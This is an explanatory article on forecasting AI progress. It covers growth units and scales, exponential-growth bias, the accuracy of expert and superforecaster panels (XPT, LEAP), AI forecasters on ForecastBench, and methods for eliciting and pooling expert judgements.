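Forecasts can also be misread if a report changes the wording of the question after people have answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked its standing panel of AI experts, LEAP, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's report originally presented this as the probability of the scenario, and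 the institute corrected it after criticism. The two can differ a lot. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to judge it as rapid, would answer 25% while giving the rapid scenario no chance.

### Units for the pace of progress

Forecasters describe progress in several units, and each makes some mistakes easier to make. A calendar year is the most familiar unit, but it doesn't show when the forecast was made. Between 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060, so opinion seems not to have changed, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37 or 38. Conversely, someone who always says "20 years away" is making the predicted date a year later every year.

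For anything that grows by a steady proportion, the common units are doubling time, growth factor per year, percentage growth per year and OOM per year. They contain the same information. If *d* is the doubling time in years, then

yearly factor = 2^(1/*d*)

OOM a year = 0.301/*d*

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The percentage is the yearly factor minus one, times 100, so growth of 200% a year means tripling, not doubling.

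Time horizon is a good quantity to practise on. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures it mainly on software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on how far back the data go. The shortest is 89 days, or 0.244 years (*d* = 0.244). At that rate the horizon doubles 4.1 times a year, which multiplies it by about 17 (2^4.1).

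| Data since | Doubling time | Yearly factor | Growth a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | about 1,600% | 1.23 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7× | about 590% | 0.84 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | about 260% | 0.56 |

Doubling times of 89 and 196 days sound closer together than the equivalent annual growth figures, 17-fold and 3.6-fold. Over three years, they give total growth of about 5,000-fold and 48-fold.

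Conversions like these work only within one quantity. Time horizon and effective compute both measure progress, but no formula converts one into the other, so a modeller has to estimate the relationship. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found this difficult (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Its model predicts when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, and the group had used time horizons to set the effective compute needed to reach that point. But it could not say what time horizon corresponds to AI that capable, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about whether the time horizon trend should speed up as effective compute grows.

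They now prefer a different unit, coding uplift, which is the speed of engineers at AI companies when they use AI divided by their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today, the excess is 0.5. After one doubling, the excess is 1 and engineers work twice as fast. After three, it is 4 and engineers work five times as fast. This unit avoids the question of what time horizon is enough, but somebody still has to judge how large the uplift is today and how large it must become.

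A research speed-up is similar but covers AI progress as a whole. It is the number of months of progress at the old rate that now happen in one month. An n-fold speed-up therefore multiplies the orders of magnitude (OOMs) gained per year by n, divides the doubling time by n, and raises the yearly growth factor to the power n. If something grows 3.6-fold a year, a twofold speed-up makes it grow 13-fold (3.6 squared), not 7.2-fold.

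The best-known figure of this kind also comes from METR. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The figure is a judgement by well-placed observers rather than a measurement. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

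### Linear and logarithmic scales

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is asymmetric around 2 on a linear scale but nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The percentiles of Epoch AI's slowdown factor follow the same pattern.

The scale of a graph's axis can affect what experts think they are agreeing to. Suppose an expert believes that the time horizon in some future year will probably be between 1 and 100 hours, with 10 as the middle estimate. On a logarithmic axis, 10 is halfway along the interval, but on a linear axis it is near the left end, with about nine-tenths of the interval to its right. An expert who sees only the linear graph may feel that the upper end is too high and lower it, without having learned anything new about AI.

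The size of a revision also depends on whether it is measured as a share of the wait or in years. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for full automation of occupations fell from 142 to 93, a drop of about 35% in both cases. Measured in years, the revision for occupations looks much larger, because that date moved 48 years earlier while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13.

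The midpoint between two experts' answers depends on the unit used to average them. Suppose one expert thinks that time horizons will double every 89 days and another says every 196 days. Averaging the doubling times gives 142.5 days, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Averaging the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth per year gives 7.9-fold, and averaging the yearly growth factors gives 10.4-fold.

A few huge answers can dominate a linear average. Among respondents to the 2023 survey who gave a number of years, the median wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years.

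### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to extend a growing quantity by adding roughly the same amount each year, even when it grows by a constant factor. Psychologists call this exponential-growth bias. Forecasters who think in calendar years or in hours of time horizon are more prone to it than those who think in orders of magnitude, because steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

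The clearest hint of it in AI forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Three groups forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. Each group's year-end forecast implies a rate of growth, which can be extended to the date when the horizon would reach eight hours, assuming it keeps growing either by the same factor or by the same amount in each period.

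| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours by multiplying | Eight hours by adding | Group's own median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a straight line through their short-range forecasts. The experts and the public gave later dates than a straight line through theirs would imply. If METR's three doubling times also hold for the 80% horizon, that horizon would reach eight hours between November 2026 and August 2027.

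Exponential-growth bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that forecasters had the bias. They may have expected money, electricity or data to run short. A person who thinks the trend might break should also give a later 50% date than the trend implies. And the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

Recent forecasts are consistent with this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all were too slow, except those of AI company leaders, which were slightly too optimistic. His own March 2025 article estimated what a "continuation of trend" would mean for the end of 2026, and was still too low. His comparison can't show whether forecasters failed to multiply or reasonably expected growth to slow. Multiplying isn't always safer, since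 extending the sixfold growth in AI chip sales beyond 2023 would have produced a forecast that was too high.

### What "three times as fast" meant in METR's pilot study

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to ask a small panel a precise question about the pace of AI progress. They wanted to know how people would interpret test results showing that AI can automate AI research, particularly whether such automation would make progress at least three times as fast.

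Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The experts had experience in technical AI work or in forecasting AI. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done machine learning research. METR says these experts don't represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% in one year of a US government forecasting tournament or done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

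Participants estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

"Three times as fast" refers to growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold in total. The same increase in two years would mean 1,000-fold growth a year, which is 3 OOM a year instead of 1. A participant who took "three times as fast" to mean 30-fold a year would have pictured 900-fold growth over the two years, about a thousandth of the millionfold increase.

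The last two-year period that fits before the deadline starts at the beginning of 2027, so the acceleration has to begin by about then or, if it begins later, be much steeper than threefold.

To compare an older and a newer model, METR asked how much more compute a team would need to match the newer one using the algorithms available when the older one was made. The team would have about three months to adapt those algorithms. It is hard to decide when two very different models perform equally well. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to reason at length. METR therefore had participants estimate what an imaginary panel of experts would conclude about the models' relative economic value after using benchmarks and other investigations.

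The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and improvements made after the main training were most likely to accelerate. METR later estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice the historical rate, which is below the threefold threshold. That estimate also covers only one company's current pace, not growth over two years.

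Participants then gave the same probability assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concludes that observing this ability would resolve most of their disagreement. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters' median moved. The experts' median barely changed, which is odd given that they were supposed to be imagining strong evidence for automated research. With eight people, the median depends only on the middle two answers, so the others can change a lot without affecting it.

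Both groups would have learned little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. The strongest condition was agreement among a panel of experts that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

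The two groups were much further apart on the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. If both doubled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 36% and 0.4% would become 0.8%. The two changes would be equal on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale the experts would seem to have reacted much more strongly, with a rise of 18 percentage points compared with 0.4.

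METR treats the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Participants' written reasons also show that they interpreted the question differently despite the careful definition. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration would mean AGI, so some of the disagreement about consequences came from different interpretations of the question.

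## Which panels have forecast AI progress, and how accurate were they?

Most forecasts of AI progress can't be scored yet because they are about dates too far in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, produced some that can. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known answers.

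### How the tournament worked

The participants were superforecasters and experts on the threats, in nearly equal numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's accounts differ on which group was larger. Its September 2025 announcement of the first accuracy results lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but an earlier post in its forum series, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The count of 89 superforecasters is probably right, because a reader commenting on the earlier post gives the sample for the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk as 88.

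Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. They competed in teams for cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since payment for accuracy gives little incentive on a question about 2100, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it can't reward someone for being right when everyone else is wrong.

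*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion. Experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Karger and colleagues think this result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

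### Results on AI

Three of the resolved questions were about the best AI score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The benchmarks were MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth question was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

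The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
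| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The strength of this evidence against them depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected, which the table doesn't show. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the others, the chance would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

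The second case is probably nearer the truth, since better language models can account for all four results. A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four for the same reason. The superforecasters' 2.3% is still poor, but someone who makes a few dozen separate forecasts at that level should expect to be wrong about one of them.

### Results across all 38 questions

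The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

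Across all the questions, the group with subject knowledge and the group with general forecasting skill were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

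However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been less accurate than either group's forecast because scores rose so much. The overall result is therefore a poor argument for assuming no change in AI, but it suggests that a panel should have to show it can forecast more accurately than a trend line.

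The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual accuracy follows a bell curve, this is equivalent to an average participant becoming more accurate than 84% of the group. But the evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule was weak, and they did not demonstrably beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers also wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters held particular views about the distant future, since that might show whom to believe. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So although the benchmark results support the experts' view of AI over the next few years, they don't show that the experts were right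 about extinction.

A more direct comparison will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how opinion changes as AI does, which a single tournament can't show. It plans to survey the panel roughly every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers. The institute chose them for their standing rather than for a record of accurate forecasting,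 so it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts who answered the second survey were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions' forecasts, and these were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as in the 2022 tournament.

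Each survey, or wave, has a theme, such as AI in science or the automation of AI research. For most quantities, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

Murphy and colleagues used the percentiles to split the total variance into each expert's own uncertainty (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). A modeller who used only one typical expert's range would therefore leave out about half the variance. The standard deviation of the full distribution is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's distribution.

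The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. This was defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

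The experts' forecasts imply that the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Their median of 2050 is conditional, and the condition has an 80% chance of holding, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which falls between the conditional median and the conditional 75th percentile of 2065.

The same wave repeated a question from the first one, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. But 74% of participants stayed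 within one level of their earlier answer.

### LEAP's first checks

The fourth wave, in late 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

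A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Earlier models had together solved three different problems, but no single model had solved more than one. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time. The question counts the best result, and the chance that at least one of several such systems would do this well is higher. The forecast was wrong, but the size of the error is uncertain.

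The eighth wave's time horizon forecast is more informative. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had already happened.

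Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a higher forecast than the medians of all three groups, which were 3 to 3.5 hours. If METR's three doubling times for the 50% horizon also apply to the 80% horizon, the record would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to between 3.7 and 10.9 hours by 31 December. One model's high result can be luck, and the question doesn't resolve until the end of the year, but one more model measured at 3.5 hours would make the experts' median too low.

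### Whether to correct for pessimism

A modeller may want to shift every expert forecast of AI towards faster progress, because the misses come from different years and panels and were all underestimates. Todd's comparison, which covered many more forecasts, found the same pattern.

But early results are biased towards making forecasters look pessimistic. Both of LEAP's first checks concern the best score any model has achieved by a deadline. Because a record can only go up, the only errors that can show up before the deadline are forecasts that were too low. This doesn't apply to the tournament's benchmark questions, which had fixed dates, but those are few and closely related.

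Benchmarks also measure only part of what forecasting models need to predict. A high score on MATH shows that an AI can solve competition problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI can do a mathematician's job or raise economic output. LEAP also asks about wider effects, and its median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. It is too early to tell whether experts are also too pessimistic about this, and their climate forecasts were too optimistic about the spread of new technology.

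A modeller who accepts that experts are too pessimistic could correct for it in two ways, and the data don't show which is better. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI reached the score that experts expected for 2030 about five years early. Subtracting five years from the panel's median date for AGI gives 2045. The modeller could instead correct by proportion. The expected five-year wait for that score lasted a few months at most, and shortening the wait for AGI by the same proportion would bring the median date forward to about 2027.

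A smaller adjustment is easier to justify. For benchmarks over the next year or two, a modeller can start from the trend and ask panellists for reasons to depart from it. For AGI dates or the training requirement, the misses are a reason to widen the distribution towards earlier dates and lower requirements, but they don't show by how much. Panellists also learn from the same news. The superforecasters' 2026 forecast for an eight-hour time horizon already matched a straight line through their short-range forecast, so a correction based on mistakes made in 2022 could count the same evidence twice. (The tournament's forecasts of computing prices and training costs had early misses too, and these affect models that use them as inputs.)

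### AI systems as forecasters

Neither experts nor superforecasters have a strong record on AI, so a modeller might ask an AI to forecast instead. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to measure how well language models forecast. It uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are market questions from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. The models are compared with 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024.

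In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models and uses another model to produce a final probability. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

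"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that a difference this large would be common if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and also if one were slightly better. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions in different years, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

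The news came sooner than forecasters had expected. Earlier in 2026, LEAP had asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who gave early dates didn't think the milestone would mean much, partly because the benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one of them would eventually beat the score by luck.

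Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays where it was in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method and randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained instead that comparing a single model with the median of many people is unfair to the model. Taking medians improved forecasts by about one standard deviation in the 2022 tournament, so it does give the humans an advantage.

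Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. On market questions, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The company cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

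Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined this suspicion by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each beat the price on an uncorrected test. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

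In the institute's own runs, ordinary language models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price unchanged. Systems built for forecasting may do better without a price, but Dominus found no paired test of them with and without one.

An AI system's record on ForecastBench therefore supports using the system for questions with a market price or a long data series, such as next year's chip prices, but gives little reason to ask it about the training requirement, which has neither.

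## How are the answers of several experts combined?

A panel of ten experts produces ten distributions for each quantity, but a forecasting model usually takes only one. The experts can discuss the question until they agree on a distribution, or somebody can combine their separate answers with a formula, which statisticians call mathematical pooling. Many elicitations use both methods. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, notes that some researchers would rather keep the distributions separate unless a policy decision requires a single answer.

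### Procedures in which experts interact

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questionnaire without meeting. A facilitator collects their answers and reasons, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. The RAND Corporation developed the method for forecasting. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others and easier for people to change their minds. But when an expert moves towards the group's median, the facilitator can't easily tell whether the reasons in the summary persuaded them or they just didn't want to be an outlier.

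The IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first looks into the question alone and gives a private estimate, usually a low value, a high value, a best guess and how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names. The experts then discuss their evidence and whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula.

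SHELF, by contrast, aims for one distribution that the whole group accepts. The experts first write down their own judgements, and the facilitator displays the fitted curves side by side so the group can discuss the differences. The facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. This lets experts agree on a distribution without giving up their own opinions. Once the group agrees on this observer's median and quartiles, the facilitator fits a curve and checks it with them, as in an interview with one expert. Modellers can read the group's argument for the result. However, a forceful member can pull the group towards one view, and the final curve doesn't show how much the experts disagreed at the start.

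None of these procedures reliably settles disagreements about AI. In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

### A Delphi study on AI forecasting

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study to elicit priorities for AI forecasting research rather than probabilities. In the first round, their 15 experts answered four open questions, including which research questions and which methods the field should prioritise. The facilitators merged duplicates, grouped related answers and put the summary in a shared document for optional, anonymous comments. They received only two, both minor. In the second round, 12 of the 15 experts scored the questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

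Participants rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a mean score of 4.62. They also thought it important to know how effective long-term forecasting can be (4.1), but gave this question the lowest feasibility score of all (2.13). Among the methods, they rated hybrids of statistics and judgement most important (4.52). Extrapolation scored 4.07, well above expert elicitation (3.38) and the aggregation of expert opinion (3.34). Each average comes from only five to nine people because participants could skip items.

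Participants in the study also scored the items only once, whereas most Delphi studies let participants revise their scores after seeing the group's. A Delphi study of a model input, such as the growth of spending on training runs, would need at least one more round.

### Four pooling rules

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. If one expert gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some threshold by 2035 and another gives 60%, the pool gives 40%. For a whole distribution, the same average applies at every value:

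F(*x*) = (F₁(*x*) + F₂(*x*) + … + Fₙ(*x*)) ÷ *n*

where F(*x*) is the probability that the quantity is no higher than *x*. In a Monte Carlo simulation, this amounts to picking an expert at random in each run and drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

The modeller can also average percentiles, taking the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, then of their medians, then of their 95th percentiles. This is easier because it requires no curve fitting, and Cooke says people often do it just to summarise their data. Taking the median instead means using the middle answer at each percentile, so a few enormous answers can't dominate the result.

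The geometric mean of odds applies to the probability of a single event. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The modeller multiplies the *n* experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. If two experts say 2% and 50%, their odds are 1/49 and 1, the square root of the product is 1/7, and the pooled probability is 12.5%, compared with 26% from the linear pool.

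This rule has the advantage of giving the same result whether the experts learn something before or after the pooling. Suppose both see evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Their odds rise from 1/49 and 1 to 4/49 and 4, which pool to 4/7. Multiplying the earlier pooled odds of 1/7 by four gives the same answer. The linear pool would give 44% if the experts updated first and 58% if the modeller pooled first.

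But the rule is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 2%, the pooled figure falls from 12.5% to 1%, while the linear pool falls only from 26% to 25%. This is a serious drawback for questions about existential risk, where a change of wording has moved some people's answers by several orders of magnitude.

### Two experts, one doubling time

The choice between the linear pool and averaging percentiles matters most when experts disagree strongly. Suppose two experts forecast how many months the time horizon of AI systems will take to double, and the distribution of each is a bell curve:

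| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert B | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Averaged percentiles | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Linear pool | 3.2 | 6.7 | 13.6 |

Averaging the percentiles gives a 90% interval of 6.5 to 9.5 months, which lies in the gap between the two experts' intervals. The linear pool gives that range a probability of about 1%.

Cooke shows that this happens because the variance of the linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement makes the distribution wider. When the modeller averages percentiles, the width depends only on the widths of the individual distributions. If Expert B's whole distribution moved up by 100 months, the averaged interval would still be three months wide.

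The linear pool also gives the same answer in any unit. Averaging the experts' medians gives 8 months, but it would have given the equivalent of 6 months if they had stated their forecasts in OOM a year. The pool's median is 6.7 months either way. That median is not much use here, though, because the pool has two separate peaks and neither expert thinks 6.7 months is likely. A modeller should draw values from the whole distribution instead.

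Cooke compared the rules on 49 elicitation studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions with known answers. He tested whether the true values fell between the pooled percentiles about as often as they should. The averaged percentiles failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, and the linear pool failed it in two.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that the linear pool also did better on central estimates. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as using the pool's median. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The pool's median was close to that, but the average of the experts' medians was 533.

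The linear pool seems the safer default for AI, where even short-term forecasts have missed badly. If each expert is already well calibrated, though, adding their disagreement makes the combined distribution too wide. Murphy and colleagues cite this result and warn that the linear pool they built for LEAP is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine its forecasts. But well-calibrated experts are uncommon. Only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts passed his test individually, so the extra width usually corrects for ranges that were too narrow.

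### Weighting experts by performance

A linear pool can give experts different weights. In Cooke's method, experts answer "seed" questions from their own field as well as the questions of interest. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them soon, and use them to set the weights. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to the study by Cooke and colleagues, gives the formula.

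Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. If these are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above it. The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit these expected ones. With *N* seed questions, actual shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the organisers calculate

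2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

summed over the four ranges. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions. For one expert, the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, and the calibration score is 0.83. For an overconfident expert, they contain 2, 2, 3 and 3, so half the true values fall outside the 90% intervals, and the score is 0.014.

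The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over the plausible range. Halving the width of the 90% intervals roughly doubles the score. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the overconfident expert's information score is twice the other's, the weights are about 3% and 97%, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best combined score.

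To test the method, Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, but the answers were scored by the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights, which favours the method. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43. The researchers found better evidence for weighting when they shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. Performance varied far more between experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts really are better at this than others.

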